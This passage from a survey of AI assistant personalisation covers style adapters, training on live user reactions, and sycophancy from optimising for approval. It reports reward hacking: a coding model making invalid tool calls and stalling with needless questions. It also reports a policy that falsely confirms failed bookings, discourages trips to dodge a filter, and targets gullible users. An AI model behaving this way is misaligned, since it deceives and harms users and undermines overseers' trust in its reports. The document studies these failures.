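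Once the adapters are trained, a small classifier called the router learns to predict from the request which styles the user wants. It can choose either warm or impersonal, and either concise or thorough. It predicted the right combination for 426 of 499 test requests. If it picks a single style, PLF uses that style's adapter alone. For a warm and concise reply, PLF adds the warm and concise adapters, each weighted 0.75, and subtracts the impersonal and thorough adapters, each weighted 0.25. On validation requests that called for two styles, blends of this kind won 70% of comparisons with a prompt describing both styles, while a plain average of the adapters for those two styles won 50%.

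The next table gives PLF's overall win rate as judged by GPT-6 Luna, again counting ties as half.

| PLF compared with | Single requests | Tutoring |
|---|---|---|
| The base model | 74.3% | 64.3% |
| The same router, with style descriptions in the prompt | 61.7% | 55.3% |
| Adapters trained without feedback on each draft | 59.6% | 56.2% |
| Adapters trained to imitate full answers written with the feedback | 54.4% | 51.8% |

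Most developers would first try describing the style in the prompt. When three volunteers compared this with PLF, PLF won 56% of comparisons on both single requests and tutoring. The model judge's figure was higher for single requests and about the same for tutoring. On single requests, PLF had 43 wins, 31 losses and 22 ties, with each tie counted as half a win, and the difference could be chance. The volunteers judged how well replies suited an assigned preference rather than their own. A language model had reworded the test requests to hint at that preference, and the students in the tutoring test were simulated.

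Because PLF chooses a style before each reply, it can respond to a change in preference without retraining. Shen and colleagues tested this by switching a student's preferred teaching style partway through a lesson. The router chose the new style at the first opportunity in 40% of 1,000 lessons and never chose it in 34%, although some of those lessons ended soon after the switch. Over whole lessons, 76.7% of the students' replies to PLF contained no complaint, compared with 73.0% for the base model. But most of that lead came before the switch, and from the third turn after it the figures were 70.7% and 70.3%.

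### Training an adapter on one person's history

A developer could instead train a separate adapter on each user's own history, which would put the ten o'clock rule into the weights. In *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, Deng (2026) compared such adapters with searching the same history for 50 synthetic users. When asked about something the user had never mentioned, the adapters correctly said so 53% of the time, compared with 99% for searching the history with the same instruction to admit ignorance. An adapter might therefore invent an exception for the user's deputy as well as the manager.

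The adapters were better at recalling facts from the history. They also matched a person's writing style more closely with one base model, but not with another. They predicted real people's product ratings correctly 31.5% of the time, while always guessing the most common rating was correct 59.5% of the time. Many of their answers were in the wrong format, so the low accuracy partly reflects a failure to follow instructions.

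Per-user adapters also struggle to reason with facts that they recall almost perfectly, according to *User as Engram* (2026). An adapter could state the ten o'clock rule when asked and still accept a colleague's invitation for half past nine. Invitations rarely mention the rules that apply to them, so an assistant needs to reason with what it knows more than it needs to recall it on request.

### Correcting, running and deleting

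| | PAHF's notes | HyperHarness's code | PLF's adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user can read and correct | Notes in ordinary language | Code, which few users could check | Only the wording of the current request |
| Running cost | A search and a summary before acting, and more model calls after feedback | 2,100 to 11,800 tokens per request, including writing the code | A small classifier and no style instructions in the prompt, but the developer must train the adapters |
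| After a preference changes | An answer or a correction can replace the note | New records can enter the history, but fixed instructions stay until the code is rewritten | The router can choose another style at the next request |

The notes are the most practical place for the ten o'clock rule because a user who now wants nothing before eleven can see the outdated line and change it. With HyperHarness, the new preference might appear among the retrieved records while an instruction in the code still refers to ten, and the answering model would have to choose between them. Tan and colleagues kept each user's code fixed throughout testing, so their results don't show how often it would need rewriting.

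Notes also make it easier to keep each user's information separate, as PAHF does, so that it doesn't leak to other users. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which one simulated user's records reached another because the system searched everyone's memories together. Keeping separate stores prevented this leak, as did checking who owned each record. Neither measure would stop an assistant from telling a colleague that only the manager may book nine o'clock.

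HyperHarness exposes more of the user's history, because the model that writes the code works from all the records it is allowed to use. The finished code can also contain private preferences, so deleting a user's data means deleting both the records and the code. Training users' histories influence the shared generator, although a new user's history doesn't enter it. The training instructions forbid copying facts about training users into the generator, which reduces the risk that it contains private information but doesn't eliminate it.

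PLF's adapters are shared by design. Shen and colleagues trained the adapters for single requests on 6,400 requests from 1,242 people in a research dataset. If a developer used private emails and corrections instead, that data would shape the weights everyone uses. *Separable Expert Architecture* (2026) points out that removing one person's contribution from shared weights is computationally intractable without full retraining, and that attackers can sometimes recover training data from a model. If personal facts never enter the shared weights, a developer can remove them by deleting a file. That is another reason to keep the ten o'clock rule in a note and use shared adapters only for the tone of the refusal.

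## Training on live use

When a user corrects PAHF, the agent rewrites a note but its model stays the same. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses such corrections to change the model's weights while people keep using it. The system, released in March 2026, was built for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's computer and sends requests to a model on a server. Each new request also includes what happened after the model's last action, such as the user's reply or a program's output. A model judge evaluates that action, and the server trains the model in the background, so the user never has to wait.

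### A verdict and a hint

The judge looks for two things in the reaction. The first is whether the action seems to have done what the user wanted. The judge scores this +1 if so, −1 if not, and 0 if the reaction is unclear. Any request for a change counts as −1. The judge votes several times, and the majority vote sets the score.

The other is a hint, which is one to three sentences on what the model should have done differently. The judge writes one only if the reaction contains useful advice. "Thanks, looks good" gives a verdict but no hint, while "you should have checked the file first" gives both.

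A hint can show which words in a reply were at fault, which a verdict can't because it is a single number for the whole reply. Training uses the hint much as PLF uses its critic's advice. The same model acts as the teacher, recalculating the probabilities at every point in the reply with the hint added to the request. The hint comes from a user's reaction, whereas PLF's advice comes from a critic with a fixed description of a style.

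### One complaint becomes an update

Suppose a schoolteacher asks the assistant to comment on a pupil's homework, and it writes "Correct answer: 189 hours", as the untrained model did in one of Wang and colleagues' examples. The schoolteacher replies, "Make it friendlier and mention what the student did well." The judge votes −1, −1 and 0, so the verdict is −1. The judge also writes three candidate hints.

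The server picks the hint that agrees best with the model's existing habits. At each position $i$ in the reply, it lists the four tokens that the model finds likeliest without a hint, $S_i$, and the four it finds likeliest with hint $h$, $S_i^h$. It then counts how many tokens the two lists share and adds up the counts:

$$O(h) = \sum_i \left| S_i \cap S_i^h \right|$$

The hint "praise a specific step" scores 4 at the first word if it keeps all four likely words on the list, and "use plenty of emojis" scores 2 if it keeps only two. The method uses the hint with the highest total, because a teacher that favours words the model would almost never use makes training unstable.

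The rule would give a perfect score to a hint that changed nothing, but it seems to help in practice. In a test with a 32-billion-parameter model, users needed an average of 12.5 sessions with the rule before the assistant met their preferences, compared with 16.1 when the server picked hints at random. Training on verdicts alone took 15.8, so randomly chosen hints were no better than none.

For each of the four likeliest tokens $v$, the server next calculates an advantage:

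$$A_v = w_v \,\operatorname{clip}\big(\log \pi_T(v) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(v),\, -1,\, 1\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the reply, $\pi_T$ is the same model with the hint, and $w_v$ is the token's share of the old model's probability among the four. The clip function cuts off any value below −1 or above 1. With made-up probabilities for the first word of the comment, the calculation looks like this:

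| First word | Without the hint | With the hint | Log difference, clipped | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 20% | −1 | −0.60 |
| The | 20% | 10% | −0.69 | −0.14 |
| Your | 15% | 30% | +0.69 | +0.10 |
| Great | 5% | 40% | +1 | +0.05 |

Training makes replies less likely to open with "Correct" and more likely to open with "Your" or "Great". Without clipping, the log difference for "Great" would be 2.08, and real differences can be far more extreme. In a separate experiment on mathematics with tools, half of the replies hit the length limit by the end of training without clipping, compared with a fifth with clipping.

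When Wang and colleagues trained on the four most likely candidate tokens, users needed 10.3 sessions on average, compared with 31.0 when training used only the tokens the model had written. This makes sense, because the written tokens show only that "Correct" was a poor start, not that "Your" would have been better.

The final loss adds the two signals together with equal weight:

$$L_i = L_i^{\text{verdict}} + \sum_{v \in S_i} \max\big(-A_v\rho_v,\; -A_v \operatorname{clip}(\rho_v,\, 0.8,\, 1.28)\big)$$

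The ratio $\rho_v$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the reply. The second clip removes any gain in the objective from raising a token's probability by more than 28% or lowering it by more than 20%. The verdict term has the same form, but uses the verdict as the advantage of every token in the reply.

In the example, the verdict of −1 therefore makes the number 189 less likely too, although it was right. The hint doesn't have this effect. A friendlier comment would still contain the right answer, so the teacher assigns 189 about the same probability as before. If the user's reaction contains no advice, the update uses only the verdict. The server starts an update once it has collected 16 such samples.

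### Nothing to compare a live reply with

GRPO normally compares several attempts at one task, but a user sees only one reply to each message. Wang and colleagues therefore drop the comparison and use the verdict (+1, 0 or −1) as the advantage.

Using raw verdicts without a baseline makes learning noisier, particularly with users who are easy to please. Suppose a user approves 15 of 16 replies, with approval scored as +1 and rejection as −1. The average verdict is 0.875. If the server subtracted this average, each approved reply would have an advantage of about +0.13 and the rejected one about −1.88, so training would concentrate on the rejected reply. With raw verdicts, the server reinforces each of the 15 ordinary replies, including their incidental wording, as strongly as it discourages the bad one. These accidental effects would mostly cancel out over a very large number of replies, but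 not in a batch of 16. A running average for each user, similar to PARPO's anchor, could serve as the baseline.

A bigger problem for an email assistant is that the judge also scores tool calls, and its instructions are to score them positively if the result contains no error. If the assistant sends a tactless email and the mail program confirms that it was sent, the call earns +1. EmailBench showed that such a confirmation means little. The +1 stands even if the user complains in the next message, because the judge applies that complaint to the assistant's latest reply, not to the earlier decision to send.

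### Three users and their homework

Wang and colleagues tested the system with three simulated users, all played by Qwen3-32B. The assistant was the much smaller Qwen3-4B, which also served as the judge. In each session, a user gave it one task based on a school mathematics problem:

- A student wanted solutions that didn't look as if an AI had written them, which meant no bold text, numbered lists or boxed answers.
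- A teaching assistant wanted detailed grading of at least 100 tokens.
- A teacher wanted friendly comments, with phrases such as "well done!"

The users' opening messages never mentioned these preferences. The test measures how many sessions it took for the assistant's first reply to meet the user's preference three times in a row. In joint training, all three users shared one model and its updates, while in separate training each had their own. The table shows averages over the three users and five runs. Mem0 and Cognee are memory systems that leave the weights unchanged.

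| Method | Sessions, users together | Sessions, users separate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw-RL, verdicts and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Verdicts only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Adding hints to the verdicts cut the number of sessions needed by more than a quarter. Training on hints alone was slow, probably because many reactions contain none.

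The comparison with memory is less favourable to training. Users needed almost the same number of sessions with their own trained model as with Mem0, and the student needed more (19.2 against 13.4). Training also used eight graphics processors. Wang and colleagues point out that memory systems make every prompt longer while trained weights do not, but a developer who trained a model for each user would have to store and run every user's weights separately.

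Even Mem0's figure seems surprisingly poor, since any of these preferences would fit in a one-line note such as "no bold text or numbered lists". If the system had stored that note after the first complaint and the model had followed it, a few sessions would have been enough. Either the notes were bad or this small model often ignored them, and a stronger model might do much better with the same notes.

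The lead under joint training has two likely causes. Three users fill a batch of 16 samples sooner than one, so each benefits from an update after fewer of their own sessions. The users also seem to have helped each other, since they needed about 31 sessions in total with a shared model, compared with 45 with separate ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the three goals are connected. A fuller and more conversational style would partly satisfy all three users.

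That depends on the users' preferences being compatible. The three users set different tasks, so the model can tell from the request whether to solve, grade or encourage. If a second teacher sent the same opening message but wanted blunt comments, a shared model would have the same problem that the pooled reward model had with the clashing invitation. The experiment doesn't test this case, although it is the usual one when thousands of people ask an assistant to decline a meeting.

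The results show that a small model can learn simple habits of style fairly quickly from ordinary complaints, but they are weak evidence that it can learn anything subtler. The simulated users reliably complained when a reply fell short, which real users don't, and the success test didn't check whether the mathematics was still right. The test could also reward overdoing the style. After training, for example, the assistant replaced "Correct answer: 189 hours" with nine sentences of praise for the pupil and five emojis.

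### When the preference is the problem

An assistant can suit its user better without doing more good. If the student's school forbids AI help, each successful update makes the assistant better at helping the student deceive the teacher. The judge is instructed to assess only whether the reply fulfilled the user's intent, so an honest refusal would count as a failure if the student repeated the request, and training would make refusals rarer. To prevent this, a developer would need a limit that users' reactions can't change.

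(The paper gives two conflicting accounts of this user. The main text describes a student trying to avoid the appearance of relying on AI, but the printed instructions for the simulation describe one who wants to understand the homework, and forbid asking the assistant to hide its help. It isn't clear which version produced the results.)

Wang and colleagues warn that false corrections or malicious instructions could poison a model that learns from them directly. The risk is greater with a shared model, because one person's bad feedback changes the assistant for everyone. They also warn that the weights may come to contain private information, which would make the model attractive to attackers.

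### A coding assistant that trains on its customers

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, already trains its widely used coding model, Composer, on users' live reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards and updates all the weights. It then tests the new version to make sure it isn't worse, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

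The argument for training on live use is that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so training on real users avoids the errors of a simulated user. The short cycle also matters because users are reacting to nearly the same model that Cursor is about to update. Training on old reactions would make it easier to reinforce a habit beyond the point where it helps.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, in which different users get different versions at the same time. With real-time training, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. These gains are small, but they were measured on people's real work, unlike almost all other training results on personalised tasks. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates or margins of error. The faster responses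 could also explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

Learning from real users' reactions took far more data than learning from OpenClaw-RL's simulated ones. Jackson and colleagues describe the signal as noisy and say that progress takes large batches, whereas OpenClaw-RL updates its model after 16 samples. Cursor can use this method because it pools data from its customers, so its model learns what they have in common. A single person will never produce billions of tokens of email. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations or types of work, which would be more personalised but still far from a model tailored to one user's email.

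The user's reaction can be very simple. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source experiment with code completion in which pressing the Tab key counts as acceptance. If the user does anything else, or does nothing for ten seconds, the suggestion counts as rejected. This signal is easy to collect and needs no judge, but a good suggestion is recorded as rejected if the user stops to answer the phone. A ten-second limit would be useless for email, since people often leave a good draft until later in the day.

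### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer learned to exploit two faults in its reward. The first was that Cursor discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. These attempts never earned a negative reward, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

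The second problem was harder to spot because asking clarifying questions is often desirable. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions instead. Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it, while a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept has an expected reward of −0.2, so the model does better by asking a question, even if it has nothing to ask. Jackson and colleagues noticed the problem because they were monitoring how often Composer edited code. They changed the reward to stop the decline in edits, but don't say how.

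In both cases, the model had found an action that drew no penalty when a proper attempt probably would have. OpenClaw-RL may have a similar gap, since it scores an unclear reaction as 0. An assistant that expected a complaint could learn to reply so vaguely that the user had nothing definite to object to. Nobody has reported this, but a developer could watch for it as Cursor did, by tracking how often the assistant completes a task instead of asking or stalling.

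The second fault also makes Cursor's 2.28% gain in the A/B test harder to interpret. If a model edits only when it is confident, users will keep a larger share of its edits, even if it does less useful work. Without the number of edits in each half of the test, we can't rule this out as the cause of the gain.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because real users trying to get something done will complain. The argument is convincing for code, which soon fails if it is wrong. It is less convincing for an inbox, where users may not see what the assistant left out and may approve of something that is bad for them.

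Cursor's later model, Composer 2.5, also learns from a teacher that is given a corrective hint, according to the website Random Chaos. The method is therefore now used outside research systems, although the hints address the model's misbehaviour in training and are not necessarily based on user complaints.

### What the makers of personal assistants disclose

It is unclear whether the personal assistants released in the autumn of 2026 learn in the same way. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of its launch announcement, describes dots as learning continuously from feedback and picking up each user's preferences, ways of thinking and standards of work. In December, OpenAI wrote that they "learn what matters to you". Both descriptions would fit either an assistant that keeps notes or one whose weights change. Users can also set preferences through Custom Rules, according to OpenAI's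 *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

Users can connect Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive to ChatGPT. OpenAI says that it does not train its general models on data taken directly from these services, or on anything derived from that data, with three exceptions. It may train on the data if the user pastes or uploads it into a chat, if ChatGPT includes it in a response, or if the user submits the conversation as feedback, for instance with a thumbs up or down.

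These exceptions cover much of what an email assistant does. Suppose ChatGPT summarises a client's message and the user gives the summary a thumbs down. The summary is part of a response, and the thumbs down makes the conversation feedback, so two of the exceptions apply whether or not the client agrees.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. If a user turns off the setting "Improve the model for everyone", OpenAI does not use data from connected apps to improve its models, even when that data appears in a conversation. OpenAI doesn't specify whether this also covers conversations the user has rated. For business, enterprise and education accounts, OpenAI doesn't train on workspace data by default, according to its *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*.

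Memory has a separate setting. ChatGPT can use eligible information from a connected inbox to personalise its answers even if the user has opted out of training. This follows the same division between private notes and shared weights, so a person can have an assistant that remembers their habits without contributing their mail to a general model. Neither help page mentions dots, so although the pages are a reasonable guide to OpenAI's approach, they don't prove what happens to mail that a dot reads.

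None of these rules apply to Meta's Muse or to Duet, the assistant Anthropic launched in the same market in October. BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* reports that Anthropic has a general setting that lets people with Free, Pro and Max accounts opt out of training on their chats. But that setting is older than Duet and may not cover a connected inbox. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic trains on the mail that Duet reads or on users' reactions to Duet's work. It is also unclear whether Meta does either with Muse.

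The companies have a commercial reason to be careful with such data. Siegler thinks that getting people to connect their email is one of the main hurdles for all these assistants, and that a single breach of trust could put any of them out of business. But this caution makes training harder, because the emails users least want to share often contain the best evidence of what they would have wanted the assistant to do.

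## When users' approval becomes the reward

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of its release because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An email assistant that learns from its users' reactions could go wrong in the same way, and the harm might take longer to show.

### The GPT-4o update

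The updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, also encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced users' doubts and anger, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users when the situation calls for something else.

OpenAI combines several rewards in training, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. This update added a reward based on the thumbs ratings and made other changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

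An example with invented numbers shows how small changes could have this effect. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs ratings have 20% of the weight, the honest reply scores 0.72 and the flattering one 0.58. If they have 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.60. The order flips at 37.5%, so several small increases might have no visible effect until one takes the weight past that point. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights or said how much each change contributed.

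OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, but none tracked sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. This was weak reassurance, because the trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model had just been trained to get better ones. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

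OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt. On Monday, it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, written a few days before the longer account, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily and to let users choose between several default personalities. It later added that it would test for sycophancy before releases, and would block a release over bad behaviour even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. Of these promises, only the one about long-term satisfaction would change what the model learns. Testing and blocking releases would catch a bad model after training.

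### Training on approval alone

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already examined what a policy learns if approval is its only reward. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with simulated users in four settings: therapy conversations, advice about risky habits, political questions, and bookings for travel, restaurants or events.

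In each round, the policy talked to users played by a language model, which rated its replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations became good examples and the bottom sixteenth bad ones. The training method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, learns from single outputs labelled good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings better than methods that need pairs of outputs.

The model had been through safety training and at first behaved well almost everywhere. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users to take drugs or steal if they wanted to hear that.

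The booking task is the closest to office work. The user asks for a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users gave poor ratings when the policy admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had worked, to talk the user out of the trip, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened. Similarly, a user whose assistant fails to send an email may not find out until the recipient complains.

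### A gullible minority

In those experiments, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then split the therapy users into two groups. Some had profiles that described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they approved when it encouraged their habits. The rest were described as independent and preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the policy learned to encourage those users' habits and to advise everyone else properly.

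The policy could target susceptible users even when no text described them as gullible. In another version, half the users were susceptible, and the only clue was their favourite colour, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the others. The policy learned to target the users who liked red. When the opening messages were identical, it used the rest of the conversation to tell users apart, though less accurately. In that case, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

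As with the clashing invitations, the policy can earn more by adapting to each user. If 98% of users approve only of honest advice and 2% approve only of encouragement, a policy that is honest with everyone gets 98% approval, while one that tells each user what they want to hear gets 100%. The extra two points come entirely from the users the policy harms, but the reward does not distinguish this from learning that 2% of users like shorter emails.

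These users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. They argue that the problem would arise even if only a small minority of real users reacted like the simulated ones, which seems plausible.

### Filters and added safety data

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix general safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the policy behaved harmfully in many therapy conversations.

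The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried several versions, including one that gave the filter written principles and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

In the booking task, filtering stopped the policy from lying about the error, but the policy learned instead to discourage users from booking, for instance by raising doubts about the trip. The filter had access to the error messages, and its instructions described hiding them as deception. But asking whether someone really wants to travel can look considerate, so it is harder to catch than a false confirmation. An office assistant that couldn't find a free slot might similarly suggest that the meeting wasn't necessary.

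### Why the average looks normal

Suppose harmful replies rise from 1% to 90% for the gullible 2% of users and stay at 1% for everyone else. The overall rate rises only to about 2.8%. A reviewer who read 200 randomly chosen conversations would see about four from the affected group. If the developer's test questions come without user profiles, the policy has no evidence that a user is gullible, and the measured rate could stay at 1%.

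Williams and colleagues similarly found that policies trained with only susceptible users often scored about the same as the original model on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ at all. Adding safety data improved the scores even though the harmful behaviour remained, so a developer could easily have concluded that the safety data had worked.

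Personalisation makes this harder to detect because a personal assistant is supposed to treat people differently. An assistant that is frank with one manager and soothing with another may be giving each what they want. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse if each user has their own adapter. A developer can still look for it by sending the same request with and without a user's profile and checking whether the differences between the responses are justified.

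### Profiles, memory and agreement

Several researchers have made such comparisons with existing models. They didn't train the models on users' approval, so their results show only how a model's behaviour changes when it has more information about the user.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks. The researchers then asked five models about ten personal conflicts, adapted from online posts where most readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong. The table shows how often this happened without any context, and the change in percentage points when the model also received a student's conversations or a memory profile based on them.

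| Model | No context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may account for much of their effect. Unrelated conversations that revealed nothing about the student also raised the rate, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so knowledge of the user explains only part of the increase.

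A larger test from Meta produced a smaller figure. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) sent 14 models 3,298 messages written to elicit agreement with particular fictional users. They counted agreement as a fault only if the user's claim needed correction or qualification. Putting the user's profile just before the message raised the rate of such agreement by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Using another person's profile made little difference, so the increase probably comes from the match between profile and message, not the presence of a profile.

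Notes can have a much stronger effect than profiles if they record what the user said and leave out the reply. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked the model a related question and measured how often it gave up a correct answer for the one the user's belief implied. On moral questions with a widely agreed answer, GPT-5.2 did so 6% of the time when it could read the whole conversation. When it instead read notes from one of three commercial memory systems, the rate was 18% to 41%. On science questions, the rate rose only from 1% to 3–4%.

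Suppose a user says that a tender closes on the 15th and the assistant points out that the date in the document is the 10th. A system that stores only the user's side will record the 15th. Bensal and colleagues replaced the notes of Mem0, the worst of the three systems, with summaries of about the same length that covered both sides of the conversation. On the moral questions, the rate fell from 41% to 13%, and the model recalled facts slightly better on a separate test. They warn that their summaries have no way to resolve contradictions that accumulate. Still, the result suggests that an assistant can remember its user without becoming this agreeable.

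An assistant can also confirm something it has no memory of because the user says it happened. *OP-Bench* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of sycophancy. For example, an office assistant might confirm that a client accepted a new date when there is no record of it.

### Asking again after the consequences

A developer could ask for the user's approval later instead of filtering out bad replies. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings given after the rater had seen the outcome of the advice. It used a language model to simulate these outcomes to avoid waiting for real ones.

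The reasoning can be written as two estimates of how much a reply helps:

$$V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{later}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is the user's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ is the state of the world, such as whether a television has the resolution the user needs, and $U$ is how well things turn out once the user acts. The immediate rating, $V_{\text{now}}$, depends on the user's belief about the world, $b$, while the later rating, $V_{\text{later}}$, depends on the simulation's estimate, $P$, which leaves out what the assistant said. Falsely claiming that the television has the right resolution makes $b$ more favourable and so raises $V_{\text{now}}$. The claim can't change $P$, and it lowers $V_{\text{later}}$ if the user then buys the wrong television.

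Language models supplied the ratings for training, but 200 people tested the trained assistant. Each person had a requirement for a product, asked the assistant about three options and decided whether to buy one. They rated the assistant immediately, then again after buyers had learned whether their product met the requirement. Utility was −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product at the lowest price.

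| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants received almost identical immediate ratings, so a trial that collected only those ratings would have shown almost no difference between them. On average, people who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings would have been better off buying nothing.

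Shopping suits this method unusually well because it has one clear requirement and the outcome is known straight away. Liang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of events would need more elaborate simulations.

### A deadline next month

Suppose that on 2 June a manager asks the assistant to promise a client a report by 30 June. The calendar shows that both people writing it are away until 16 June. The assistant can make the promise, or point out the problem and suggest 14 July instead.

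Suppose the manager would give the quick promise an immediate thumbs-up 90% of the time and the objection 50% of the time. Suppose also that the report has a 40% chance of being ready by 30 June and a 90% chance by 14 July. If the manager rates the response later, and approves only if the client got the report on time, the approval rates become 40% for the promise and 90% for the objection. A policy trained on immediate ratings would learn to make the promise, while one trained on later ratings would learn to object.

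Waiting also makes part of the outcome verifiable, because a program can compare the promised date with the day the report went out. That check couldn't be the whole reward, though, because an assistant rewarded only for meeting deadlines would do best by promising dates much later than necessary.

The wait is a problem for a developer. Cursor updates its coding model about every five hours, so it would have produced more than 130 new versions before the end of June, and the rating would apply to a model it had already replaced. Many other things could have delayed the report, such as a colleague's illness. A simulation avoids the wait, but it is useful only if it includes the two absences. If simulated reports are always finished on time, the assistant will learn to make the promise.

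### Whose judgement should count

A good argument against discounting users' approval is that users may know things the developer doesn't. The manager may know that this client never reads a report before August, and that an early promise will win the next contract. A developer who overrides the manager's approval because missed deadlines are bad replaces the judgement of someone who knows the client with their own. A filter also puts the company's judgement ahead of the user's, since somebody at the company has to decide what counts as harmful or who counts as gullible.

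Approval is also often informative. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Jain and colleagues warn that removing sycophancy altogether could remove kinds of personalisation and empathy that people value. They suggest showing users which memories shaped a reply and letting them decide how much the assistant personalises.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide some evidence for this side. In three large sets of human comparisons, people preferred the more agreeable reply only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

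But when users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies to their own messages. It was slightly negative in a dataset whose annotators were recruited from five countries to study differences in values. An assistant's users are more like the Chatbot Arena voters, so their approval may be least reliable when they are mistaken about moral or interpersonal questions.

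Replacing users' approval with a developer's criteria doesn't necessarily help either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write rubrics for 20 admirable qualities, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that avoided correcting the user, even when the user was wrong. A small model trained on these rubrics scored about 3 points higher on inappropriate agreement than one trained on rubrics for the opposite qualities.

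Later ratings are a partial compromise, because the user judges with more information but the developer decides which consequences to show and when to ask. If the manager sees the missed deadline but not the contract it helped to win, the second rating may be less accurate than the first. People also tend to judge a reasonable gamble harshly after it fails.

People who trust users' approval would measure ratings, choices between replies, continued use and how often users change the assistant's settings. They would also count unwarranted objections, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader records separately from unwarranted agreement. People who distrust approval would count agreement with mistaken claims, broken promises and decisions that users regret, and would compare these across groups of users instead of averaging over everyone.

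Having users rate the same action twice, before and after they know its consequences, could help show whether their first reactions are reliable. For the shopping assistant trained on immediate ratings, the average rating fell by 1.09 points out of 5 once the consequences were known. If an email assistant's ratings hardly changed after a month, that would be a good reason to trust its users' first reactions. A large drop among even a few users would be a reason to stop training on those users' first reactions.

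## Testing on underspecified requests with a scripted user

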